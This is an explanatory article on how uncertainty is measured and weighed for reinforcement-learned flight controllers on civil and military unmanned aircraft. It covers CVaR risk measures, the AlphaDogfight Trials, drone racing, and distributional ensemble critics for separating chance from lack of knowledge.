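# Uncertainty requirements for learned controllers on unmanned aircraft, in civil and military use

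## Learned flight controllers, their uncertainty and permission to fly

A learned flight controller is software that chooses an aircraft's actions using rules acquired in training, whereas conventional flight software follows rules that engineers wrote. Training usually takes place in a simulator because a controller that learns by trial and error crashes often at first. An uncertainty requirement is what the developers, or the system around the controller, must show about its chance of error before the aircraft may fly. Such requirements matter to civil operators because their drones fly over bystanders, and to armed forces because their personnel may depend on the aircraft in combat.

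Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying west at constant altitude, and its controller, which has flown only in simulation, outputs a command to turn left. Before the aircraft carries out the command, someone needs grounds for believing that the aircraft is where its sensors indicate, that it will respond as the simulated aircraft did, that the turn will have a good result, and that the controller rarely fails over many flights. Evidence for one of these beliefs may not support the others.

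### The layers of flight software

How much the proposed turn matters depends on where the learned part sits in the flight software. Engineers divide that software into layers. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) traces this arrangement in the guidance, navigation and control scheme of the Apollo missions. The fastest layer is stabilisation, often called the inner loop, which moves the control surfaces or changes the motor speeds many times a second to keep the aircraft steady. Guidance, often called the outer loop, sits above it. Guidance works out a path, passes down a reference to follow, such as a heading or a speed, and receives the tracking error in return. Navigation estimates position, velocity and attitude (the aircraft's orientation) for both.

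Mission autonomy, at the top level, turns a mission order into tasks and manoeuvres. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes the same structure for spacecraft, where a mission planner, traditionally a human, selects the tasks and tells the operator whether the mission is still feasible.

Learning can be used at any of these levels. In the stabilisation experiments of *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), a network ran about 400 times a second on a quadcopter's onboard flight computer. The researchers switched off the rotors in mid-air, let the quadcopter fall for one to three seconds and gave the network control. The quadcopter recovered in all 13 trials. One level up, the network in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement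 Learning* (2026) commands total thrust and rotation rates, and conventional onboard controllers stabilise the vehicle. The learned supervisor in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) works at a higher level still, adjusting the airspeed, altitude and heading commands sent to an ordinary autopilot. For mission autonomy, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers can break an air-to-air engagement into simpler tasks for a controller to learn.

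Some designs combine guidance and flight control in one network. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko built a small aircraft to intercept drones of the kind now used for long-range strikes (*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, 2026). Its network takes in filtered camera data and the aircraft's own motion and sends commands to the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second, bypassing the autopilot. The aircraft intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flight. An ordinary autopilot beneath a learned guidance layer keeps the aircraft upright even on a bad heading, though it may still hit terrain. The interceptor has no such backup, and any check on a command has to finish within 20 milliseconds.

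Neural networks were used in flight control before this recent work. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. In flights between 2006 and 2008, a network that adapted in the air helped control the aircraft. It improved pitch control under structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight gain in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations triggered by the pilot's own corrections. Design revisions brought marked improvement by 2009, but NASA remained concerned about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, and verification became a main aim of the successor project. Unlike the F-15B network, which kept adapting during flight, the interceptor's network finishes its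 training on the ground, so testers can at least examine the same network that will fly.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Most of these recent controllers come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Bryant, Gleason and MacAllister of General Atomics, a maker of military drones, give a simple example in *Uncertainty Aware Distributional Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2024). Their simulated aircraft can only change its rate of turn.

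The aircraft starts 45 nautical miles east of a finish line with a random heading. A radar covers the shortest routes, and the run ends if it detects the aircraft. The modelled probability of detection falls steeply with distance, from 37% at 3 nautical miles to about 2% at 6.

The *state* is the aircraft's situation at one moment, here in essence its position and heading. The *action* is a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator converts to a turn between the sharpest left and the sharpest right. The *reward* is the score for each step: a small amount for closing on the line, and 100 for reaching it. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, in this case a neural network, and training consists of changing the numbers inside that network. The *return* is the total reward collected from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted. Written out, training looks for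 the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r is the reward and γ is a discount factor a little below one. In words: over all the ways a flight might go under this policy, make the average discounted total as large as possible. The discount factor determines how far ahead the policy looks. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised it from 0.99 to 0.999. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61% of its value under the first setting and 95% under the second.

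A second network, the *critic*, predicts the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state and keeping to the policy afterwards. If Q(s, a) is that prediction, it should satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

with s′ and a′ the next state and action. (Bryant and colleagues print this line without γ, though their definition of the return requires it.) Training works both networks together. The policy proposes a turn, and the simulator returns a reward and a new state. The critic moves its prediction towards the reward plus its own discounted prediction for what comes next. Then the policy shifts towards the turns that the critic scores more highly. Bryant and colleagues repeated this for about a million steps, and it failed until they made the problem easier at the start, with a radar of much shorter reach that they strengthened in two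 stages.

The objective is an average, so a policy can score well while some of its flights end very badly. One response is to use a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose a gust hits the aircraft as it begins its turn. Nobody could have predicted that gust. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. It comes from chance in the world, so more training data cannot remove it, but a controller can still allow for it. In AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), Thom Badings and Nils Jansen show a delivery drone with two routes to its target. Their method sends the drone through a short, narrow gap between obstacles when turbulence is weak, and the long way round when turbulence is strong.

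A strong enough gust can stall the aircraft, so that the wing loses lift. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did not model flight beyond the stall. In training, they penalised high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) to keep the network away from that region. If the real aircraft stalls anyway, the network has no reliable information from its training about that condition. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which relevant data can reduce. Further training in the same simulator would not reduce it, because the simulator does not model flight beyond the stall.

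Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use a car to distinguish chance from lack of knowledge. If the same force is applied to the car many times, its speed will differ slightly each time because of chance. Knowing only that its mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg is a lack of knowledge, which weighing the car would reduce. They also point out that the two kinds of uncertainty can mix. At an unfamiliar airfield, gusts occur by chance, but nobody has yet measured the probability of a strong one. The distinction is also partly practical, since what counts as irreducible depends on which measurements are realistic to make.

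### Calibration and unfamiliar conditions

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a controller or monitor gives and the frequencies observed. Suppose a monitor gives a 90% probability of a safe turn on 1,000 occasions. Its 90% is calibrated if 900 of the turns are safe, and overconfident if only 750 are. The interceptor's target detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability only if somebody has counted and found that about nine in ten such detections are real.

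Good calibration over a whole set of flights can hide poor calibration in part of the set. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 turns take place in weather like that of the training, and 870 of those are safe. The other 50 take place in a crosswind stronger than any in the simulator, and 30 of those are safe. The total is still 900 safe turns in 1,000, which matches the stated 90%, but only 60% of the turns in the crosswind are safe.

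That crosswind is *out of distribution*, which means it is unlike the conditions in the controller's training data. Whether a condition is out of distribution depends on what the controller trained on, so calm air can be out of distribution for a controller that trained only in storms. An unusual combination of measurements can also be out of distribution, even when each one is in its normal range.

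Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, expect that the model will lack confidence and its actions will be untrustworthy in scenarios absent from training. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, starts from the observation that learned models can be wrong with full confidence on data they were not trained on. If this happens even some of the time, a high confidence figure cannot by itself show that conditions are familiar.

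### Four objects of uncertainty

For a learned flight controller, uncertainty can be about any of four things, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The first source of uncertainty is the aircraft's *state*. The interceptor tracks its target with a single camera in the nose, and in the simulation the detector finds a visible target in about 40% of frames at 150 metres and 18% at 300. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of motion, fills the gaps between detections and continually estimates its own error. Van Hamersveld and colleagues give the network that error estimate and the time since the last detection, so that it can learn to behave differently when the target's position is uncertain. The error estimate still depends on the filter's assumption of constant acceleration, which will fail if the target changes direction suddenly.

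Uncertainty about the *dynamics* concerns what happens next, given the state and the action, so a perfect camera would not reduce it. To build their simulator, van Hamersveld and colleagues treated the fuselage as a uniform box and the wing as a flat plate, then fitted the aerodynamic coefficients to data from three flights. Any error in these approximations or coefficients would make the simulator mispredict how the real aircraft responds to a command. Badings and colleagues describe one way to handle such uncertainty, which is to replace each single probability with a range and choose the policy that does best under the worst model the ranges allow. If a turn ends clear of the radar with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and inside its reach with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible probability of ending clear is 0.6, because the two must add up to one.

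The critic predicts the *return*, and uncertainty about the return includes much of the other uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists the rewards, the changes of state and the policy itself as sources of randomness. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the aleatoric part is the spread of the predicted returns, while the epistemic part is greatest in states that training seldom visited. Ensemble methods, which use several critics, and distributional methods, which predict a whole range of returns, try to estimate these parts. But the return is calculated from rewards that a person chose. Bryant and colleagues put no explicit penalty on detection, so a detected aircraft loses only the rewards it would have collected had the run continued. If a designer leaves a hazard out of the reward, the critic's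 prediction of the return can be accurate, and its low uncertainty justified, even as the aircraft flies into the hazard.

The last object is the controller's overall *failure rate*, or how often the complete system fails across its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. This rate is a property of many flights and cannot be observed at any single moment. The Stanford AI Lab treats estimating it as a separate task, which requires a model of how likely different sequences of disturbances are. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also covers failure-probability estimation separately from run-time monitoring, which watches a system as it operates. A controller's return, the total reward it earns in a run, is not a substitute for its failure rate. Bryant and colleagues' baseline controller earned an average return of 76, compared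 with 101 for the best run, yet the radar caught it in 24.7% of evaluation runs.

A low failure rate is not enough to decide whether to make the proposed turn, because a controller that fails once in 100,000 flights may be almost certain to fail on the one flight where ice has changed the shape of the aircraft's wing.

### Who gives permission to fly

The authority that judges these uncertainties depends on who operates the aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft, which federal regulations define as all aircraft other than public ones. According to a draft FAA circular, an aircraft's public status depends on its operator and the type of operation, and is not granted by the agency. The FAA has only limited oversight of public aircraft, and the government body that runs the operation is responsible for airworthiness, although the flight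 must still obey the rules that apply to all aircraft in the national airspace (FAA, 2014). The statute on public aircraft covers the armed forces in a separate paragraph, and they approve their own aircraft. The Department of the Air Force requires every air system it owns, leases or operates to have an airworthiness assessment and an approval from the department's own authority before the system first flies for the department. When the department buys services that use civil aircraft and those aircraft remain in civil operation, its authority bases its approval on the existing FAA certificates.

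According to the U.S. Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a military approval affirms that assessors measured the aircraft against the required standards and that the appropriate authority has accepted the remaining risk to aircrew, ground crew, passengers and third parties. Airworthiness means the ability "to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. Warfighters, the US military's term for service members who use or depend on a system, need more than this from a learned controller. In Bryant and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft that flies steadily into radar coverage has failed its mission, even though it may have been airworthy throughout.

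## Why bad outcomes weigh more in flight and combat than in games

Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in games, where the usual objective is to maximise the average return. Bryant and colleagues argue that this objective may be acceptable in a game but not on an unmanned aircraft. Krupani, Bryant and colleagues (2025) repeat the argument in *Uncertainty Uses in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment*. They worry that maximising an average can produce a balance between reward and risk that nobody intended. In their view, warfighters and the systems that assist them have to give more weight to bad outcomes. Both papers illustrate the point with a choice between two buttons.

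### Averages, worst cases and CVaR

Suppose a controller must choose between two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1, and button B gives 4 or −1 with equal chance. A controller that maximises its average reward presses B, which averages 1.5. A controller that maximises its worst possible reward presses A, because the worst A can give is 1 and the worst B can give is −1.

A bad result matters more when the player can't carry on after it. Over 100 presses, A pays 100 in total and B pays 150 on average. B pays more than A about 97% of the time because later wins make up for the losses, as they do in a long series of games. But suppose a loss on B breaks the machine. A player who always presses B then wins once, on average, before the loss that ends play, and finishes with about 3. A player who presses A 100 times still gets 100. A crash is much more like the loss that breaks the machine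 than like a loss in a series of games.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. Call its chosen worst fraction of cases α, and take 100 presses of B that give 50 wins and 50 losses. For α = 0.7, ignore the 30 best results. The remaining 70 are 50 losses and 20 wins, which add up to 30, so the CVaR is 30/70, or about 0.43. For any α of at least 0.5, the same calculation gives

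$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(B) = \frac{0.5 \times (-1) + (\alpha - 0.5) \times 4}{\alpha} = 4 - \frac{2.5}{\alpha}$$

Button A's CVaR is 1 for every fraction α. Button B's CVaR is higher than A's when α is above 5/6, equal to it at 5/6, and lower below that. When α is 0.5 or less, the calculation includes only B's losses, so B's CVaR is −1.

The choice of α determines what share of the best outcomes CVaR ignores. At α = 1 it ignores none and equals the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. α is not a probability of failure, and a controller trained with α = 0.7 may still fail often. Bryant and colleagues used 0.7 for their simulated aircraft without explaining the choice. In the button example, 0.7 favours A and 0.9 favours B. No calculation can settle which value is right, because somebody has to decide how much average performance to give up for better results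 in the bad cases.

A strict worst-case rule avoids that decision but is hard to use in flight. The worst possible result of almost any take-off is a crash, so the rule rates a good take-off the same as a reckless one unless someone limits which events count as possible.

### How flight differs from a game

The button example shows that the average and the bad cases can point to different choices. A contest that was part game and part flight helps to explain why the bad cases should count for more in flight. In 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, and its staff describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The winner, a program called Falco from the small company Heron Systems,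 then fought a human pilot.

A simulated fighter can fly again immediately after a crash. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Falco trained on at least 4 billion examples, and at the first trial the competing programs struggled even to fly the aircraft. Those early failures used computing time, but on a real aircraft each one could have destroyed the airframe and prevented any later flights.

Learned controllers also get few real test flights. The US Air Force later put them in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew them against a human fighter pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights, with safety pilots aboard who never had to take over. A fault that appears on one flight in 100 would have about an 81% chance of not appearing in 21 flights. In a million simulated fights, it would appear about 10,000 times, provided that the simulator could produce it.

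Flight and combat also differ from games in who gets hurt. Bryant and colleagues note that a failure in a closed environment typically harms only the machine, whereas failures in less regulated environments have injured and killed operators and bystanders. Their evidence is a news report on Tesla's driver-assistance systems, but the reasoning also applies to aircraft. A games player who accepts a gamble bears the loss and collects the winnings, while someone who lives under a flight path bears part of the risk without having chosen it. Better average performance over other flights does not help a person whom the aircraft hits.

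A computer game can serve for both training and competition, but an aircraft's simulator only approximates the aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) reports that even changing the computer affected the controller built by Lockheed Martin, the runner-up in the trials. Identical networks given identical inputs produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but the controller acted 50 times per simulated second, so they built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by rounding the network's inputs and outputs during training. Real air and real sensors differ from a simulator by far more than one part in a million, and the trials included no sensor noise.

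Finally, an enemy need not follow the rules of the contest. Each fight in the trials was one against one, with guns only, and each program knew exactly where its opponent was. In war, an enemy can bring a second aircraft, fire a missile or deceive the sensors. An enemy also looks for weaknesses, so the conditions a controller meets are not a random sample of those in its training. The human pilot looked for a weakness in his last fight by taking the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude. According to Heron's lead developer, its programs had flown below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since worked on the problem, and Falco stayed above the minimum.

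Irreversible losses and harm to bystanders are reasons to give bad outcomes more weight, which CVaR does. But CVaR is calculated from the predicted distribution of outcomes. If that distribution is wrong because the simulator is inaccurate or the enemy tries something new, the CVaR will be wrong too, so errors in the predictions need a separate remedy.

### Whether a crash penalty is enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still judge controllers by their average reward, because the designer can give a very bad crash a very large negative reward. Suppose the losing result of button B is −L instead of −1. B's average reward is then (4 − L)/2, which is less than A's reward of 1 when L exceeds 2. If the penalty reflects how bad the crash is, the average already weights it correctly, and a separate risk measure would count it twice.

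The trials offer some support for this view. Pope and colleagues penalised their controller for flying too low. An early version lost seven of 300 evaluation fights by dropping below the minimum altitude, and the version they entered in the final lost none that way. All the versions had some penalty for low flight, so better training and design changes also contributed to the improvement. Still, ordinary rewards and extensive training can deal with a failure that is known in advance and common enough to occur during training.

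Setting the penalties is harder than the sceptic's argument suggests. Pope and colleagues' penalty for low flight was almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,200 feet and below. Dropping below the floor of 1,000 feet was fatal. The top-level network, which chose among three fighting styles, earned up to 5 per step for holding the opponent in its gunsight. With a good shot and no return fire, it could earn a positive reward at 1,100 feet, only 100 feet above the floor. That may have been the right trade in a contest, but these values don't reflect what an F-16 is worth.

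A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the team adjusted the rewards for its fighting styles until the behaviour looked right. Bryant and colleagues object that this kind of work takes a lot of experts' time. DeMay and colleagues add that rewards shaped by expert knowledge tend to encourage behaviour the designer did not intend.

Rare losses make the problem worse because the choice between A and B then depends on a failure rate that is very difficult to measure. Suppose B almost always gives a reward of 4, and the designer sets the penalty for a loss at 10,000. If losses happen once in 1,000 presses, B's average reward is about −6 and A is better. If they happen once in 10,000 presses, B's average reward is about 3 and B is better.

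A critic also has trouble learning about losses that are rare in its training data. Pope and colleagues trained theirs on batches of 256 stored experiences. If a certain loss made up one experience in 1,000, about 77% of random batches would contain no example of it. They reduced this problem by sampling the most significant experiences more often, which helps only with rare losses that have occurred in training.

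Much of this criticism also applies to CVaR. Suppose B gives a reward of 4 except for a loss of 1 once in 1,000 presses. At α = 0.7 its CVaR is 3.99, almost the same as its average, and B still scores far higher than A. A scores higher only when α is below about 0.0017. At that setting the calculation uses fewer than two results in every 1,000, so it needs an enormous number of samples. CVaR also cannot correct for a hazard that the designer left out of the reward.

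CVaR gives designers a separate setting for caution. The rewards set the value of each outcome and α sets how much the bad outcomes count, so a designer can change α without readjusting every penalty. Bryant and colleagues claim only that this reduces the need for expert tuning. The claim is most convincing for fairly common losses, like those of the original button B, and least convincing for the one-in-a-million accident that worries people most about aircraft.

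### Forbidden gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Falco beat the human pilot, an F-16 weapons instructor with the call sign Banger, by five fights to none. It relied mainly on the forward gun attack, in which an aircraft shoots at an opponent head-on as the two approach each other. Human pilots may not practise this freely. According to Aviation Week, US training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees from the target's tail. The DARPA programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said both aircraft in the final were "violating routinely" these limits.

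The simulation's scoring explains the behaviour. A simulated F-16 did damage without firing a gun, whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second rose from zero at 3,000 feet to a maximum at 500 feet. The simulation's reward counted only damage dealt, so a near miss carried no penalty. Pope and colleagues trained controllers for three fighting styles, two of them with rewards that ignored the aircraft's position relative to the opponent's tail. Those two controllers learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

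These attacks were good play under the contest's rules, so they do not prove that maximising an average makes a controller reckless. Training on CVaR would not have discouraged them, because the scoring did not penalise collisions even in the worst fights. If there was a fault, it was that the designers had left this penalty out of the reward.

The attacks also relied on conditions that no real fighter has. Falco knew its opponent's position perfectly, and its developers credited its success to very precise control of where its nose pointed. At 2,000 feet, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 35 feet. Ordinary sensor errors would make the same approach riskier, since the aircraft would be closing at high speed on an opponent that might be shooting back. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn.

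It is debatable whether the training limits should bind a combat aircraft, because they exist to prevent collisions during training and would not apply in a real fight. Banger said that following them had given him habits that Falco could exploit. He also said that in combat against a single enemy he "would love to have" an autonomous aircraft "take that high-aspect gunshot", an attack from ahead. A risk of collision that would be unreasonable with a pilot aboard can be acceptable for an unmanned fighter.

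The X-62A had people aboard, and its testers proceeded more carefully. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that fights moved into the air only after they were routinely safe in simulation. The aircraft flew defensively at first and gradually took the offensive. It often came within 2,000 feet of its human opponent.

### Drone racing, where crashes are real but cheap

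In drone racing, small quadcopters fly through a series of gates at 60 to 100 miles per hour. Human competitors steer from the ground, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. A crash breaks real hardware, but nobody is on board.

Learned controllers have become very good at drone racing. In 2022, a system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races, and its developers at the University of Zurich published the result in 2023. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that those races took place in a controlled laboratory. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi with a drone that carried a single camera and had no satellite positioning (*MonoRace*, 2026). The drone recorded faster times than three former human world champions,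 according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

But at the next championship, in January 2026, the world champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine match. They were level after eight races, and in the ninth the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to an organiser's press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

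The team lost a match and possibly a drone because of that collision. In such a format, a high crash rate can be part of a winning strategy. A controller that flies so fast that it wins 60% of its races and crashes in the other 40% would win a best-of-nine match about 73% of the time. The same controller would be a strong competitor in Abu Dhabi, but it could not be allowed to fly over a street.

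The average score is a sensible objective for a race because the organisers' scoring rule covers most of what the team cares about. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) rewarded simulated drones for finishing a lap before their opponent, with no separate reward for flying fast. The drones still learned fast flight and racing tactics, and their controllers worked on real drones without further training. These controllers transferred to real flight better than controllers rewarded for progress along the track. A flight over a town or in support of troops has no scoring rule that covers so much of what matters.

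Drone racing weakens one argument for treating flight as a special case. Controllers trained in simulation can evidently work in the real world, at least on a small aircraft and a known type of course. Racing results are less informative about safety. The fastest lap at the January championship took 12.032 seconds, but neither a lap time nor a win measures how often a drone crashes. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of autonomous racing outside specially equipped arenas, still lists safety, races that mix people with robots, and transfer from simulation among the open research questions.

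### The cost of caution

Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 low-cost drones from a single maker. Losing one of these drones matters far less than losing an F-16. If the cost of a crash alone determined how much caution is worthwhile, such drones would need little. But the people who depend on a drone may matter a great deal, and both too much caution and too little can harm them.

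Suppose an unmanned aircraft is searching for a pilot who has ejected over enemy territory. If it continues, there is an 80% chance that the pilot gets home and the aircraft survives, and a 20% chance that the enemy shoots down the aircraft and captures the pilot. If it turns back, the enemy will certainly capture the pilot. A designer who counts only the loss of the aircraft, and not the capture of the pilot, will find that turning back is best on every measure, including the average.

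Now suppose the designer scores a captured pilot as −10 and a lost aircraft as −1. Turning back always gives −10. Going on gives −11 in one case out of five and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average, at −2.2. For α of at least 0.2, the CVaR of going on is −2.2/α. At α = 0.7 this is about −3.1, and going on is still better. When α falls below 0.22, turning back has the better CVaR. A designer who chose such a small α for safety would build an aircraft that always leaves the pilot to be captured, to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing the aircraft as well.

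## The case for controllers that measure their own uncertainty

The designer of that rescue aircraft must choose α before anyone knows what conditions the aircraft will meet. If the controller could measure its own uncertainty during the flight, it could be cautious only when that uncertainty was high. Supporters of this approach want a controller that avoids risky actions, requests help from an operator when its uncertainty is high, and gives up control when its training has not covered the situation.

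The best argument for controllers that measure their own uncertainty is that nobody can list in advance everything that may go wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, Li and van Kampen, 2025) calls it impractical to model every conceivable failure before training. A written list of forbidden conditions would be just as incomplete. Software can calculate an uncertainty estimate without such a list, in any state, including those no engineer thought of. The estimate also applies to the flight in progress, unlike a failure rate averaged over many flights.

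The estimate also takes little extra work to obtain, because training already produces the critics it relies on. An aircraft does not need the critics to fly, since the policy alone chooses the actions, but Krupani and colleagues propose to keep them running. The software gives the critics the current state and the turn that the policy proposes, then reads the uncertainty from their output.

Finally, the kind of uncertainty can guide the response. If a gust might disrupt one turn, a different turn may be safer. If training never covered the situation, the controller can only guess which turn is safe, so it makes more sense to hand over control. The controller therefore needs to measure uncertainty due to chance separately from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

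### Predicting a range of returns

An ordinary critic predicts only the average return. Yu (2025), in *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*, argues that an average holds too little information for safe decisions. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns, and developers can use it to calculate any risk measure they want, such as CVaR at α = 0.7. A critic trained to predict only one risk measure would be no use to someone who wanted a different one.

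If Z(s, a) is the uncertain return itself, and not its average, then

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

The D means the two sides have the same distribution. The equation has the same form as the ordinary critic's, but without the average. If half the flights from the next state end in detection, a distributional critic should predict that split, whereas an ordinary critic would predict a return somewhere in between, which no flight actually produces.

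A network cannot output a complete curve, so Bryant and colleagues have each critic output 32 *quantiles*. A quantile is the value that a given share of returns falls below. To train the quantile for share τ, they compare the prediction q with a target return z and charge a loss of

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-q) & \text{if } z \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-z) & \text{if } z < q \end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily per point as one that is too high. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about one return in ten exceeds it. For the 10% quantile, the penalties are reversed. Once a critic has learned all 32 quantiles, CVaR at α = 0.7 is roughly the average of the lowest 22.

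These critics represent uncertainty about the return, but distributional learning can also represent uncertainty about the dynamics. In *Constrained reinforcement learning using distributional representation for trustworthy quadrotor UAV tracking control*, Wang and Boyle (2023) use it to estimate unknown aerodynamic effects for a quadcopter's tracking controller.

### Spread within a critic and disagreement between critics

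A wide range of predicted returns suggests that chance strongly affects the outcome. But a critic can predict a narrow range in a state it has hardly seen, because training never corrected the prediction. A single critic's output doesn't show when this has happened.

An *ensemble* is a group of critics whose networks start training with different random weights, so at first their predictions differ in every state. As the critics train on the same data, their predictions converge in states that training visits often but still differ in states it seldom visits. Disagreement between critics can therefore serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The spread within each critic's prediction serves as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

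Suppose there are N critics with K quantiles each, and z with subscripts i and k is the k-th quantile from critic i. Bryant and colleagues define

$$u_e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_i\,(z_{i,k}) \qquad\qquad u_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_k\,(z_{i,k})$$

The epistemic measure u_e is the variance of the critics' predictions for each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric measure u_a is the variance of each critic's own quantiles, averaged over the critics.

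In a small example, two critics each predict four quantiles. For a left turn, one predicts 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the other predicts 74, 84, 94 and 104. The critics differ by only 4 at each quantile, so u_e is only 4, but each prediction is widely spread, so u_a is 125. For a right turn, one critic predicts 84, 85, 85 and 86, and the other predicts 44, 45, 45 and 46. Each critic predicts a nearly certain result, so u_a is only 0.5, but the predictions are 40 apart, so u_e is 400 and at least one critic must be wrong.

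Krupani and colleagues later changed the epistemic measure to the variance of the critics' *average* predictions. In the example, this gives 4 and 400 again. The two versions differ when one critic predicts a certain 85 and another predicts 70, 80, 90 and 100. Both averages are 85, so the newer measure is zero, but the older one is about 31. A monitor that used the newer measure would register no lack of knowledge, even though the critics' predictions differ on whether the turn's outcome is uncertain. An advantage of the newer measures is that they add up to the variance of all the critics' predictions pooled together.

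Neither version separates the two kinds of uncertainty completely, as both General Atomics papers acknowledge. A critic may predict a wide spread of returns because it is badly trained, and u_a will wrongly include that spread as chance. The critics can also agree closely on the wrong return if the simulator they all learn from is wrong, for example about the wing's lift.

Other researchers use ensembles to improve the prediction itself. Critics tend to overestimate returns because the policy learns to choose actions they have scored too highly. *CTD4* (Valencia, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reduces this error by merging several distributional critics through Kalman fusion, which gives more weight to estimates with lower stated uncertainty. A critic that understates its uncertainty would then get too much weight, so here too the uncertainty estimates need to be accurate.

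### Training on both measures

Bryant and colleagues use the two measures while the controller is still learning. They add both to the critics' common target, which becomes

$$r(s,a) + w_e\,u_e(s,a) + w_a\,u_a(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i(s',a')$$

The weight w_e is typically positive, which rewards the controller for visiting states where the critics' estimates differ, so that the critics can learn about those states. The weight w_a is typically negative, which penalizes the controller for entering states where outcomes depend heavily on chance.

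The policy shifts towards turns whose predicted returns have a high CVaR at α = 0.7, averaged over all critics. Risk aversion therefore enters the method twice, through w_a and CVaR. Bryant and colleagues do not report the weights they used. Because the critics learn to predict the reward plus the bonuses, their quantiles no longer describe the mission's reward alone.

### Passing the radar

Bryant and colleagues trained one controller this way for the radar task and another with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Both controllers approached the radar on similar paths, but the risk-aware one then swung wider around it. The radar detected the risk-aware controller's aircraft in 13.0% of evaluation runs and the standard controller's in 24.7%. The risk-aware controller also earned a higher mean reward, 88.1 compared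 with 76.3.

The difference is large over a series of missions. If ten missions are independent, the chance that all ten go undetected is

$$(1-0.247)^{10} \approx 0.06 \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-0.130)^{10} \approx 0.25$$

for the standard and the risk-aware controller respectively. A commander who planned ten flights would have about four times the chance of getting through them all unseen. Even so, the radar would catch the better controller at least once in three such series out of four.

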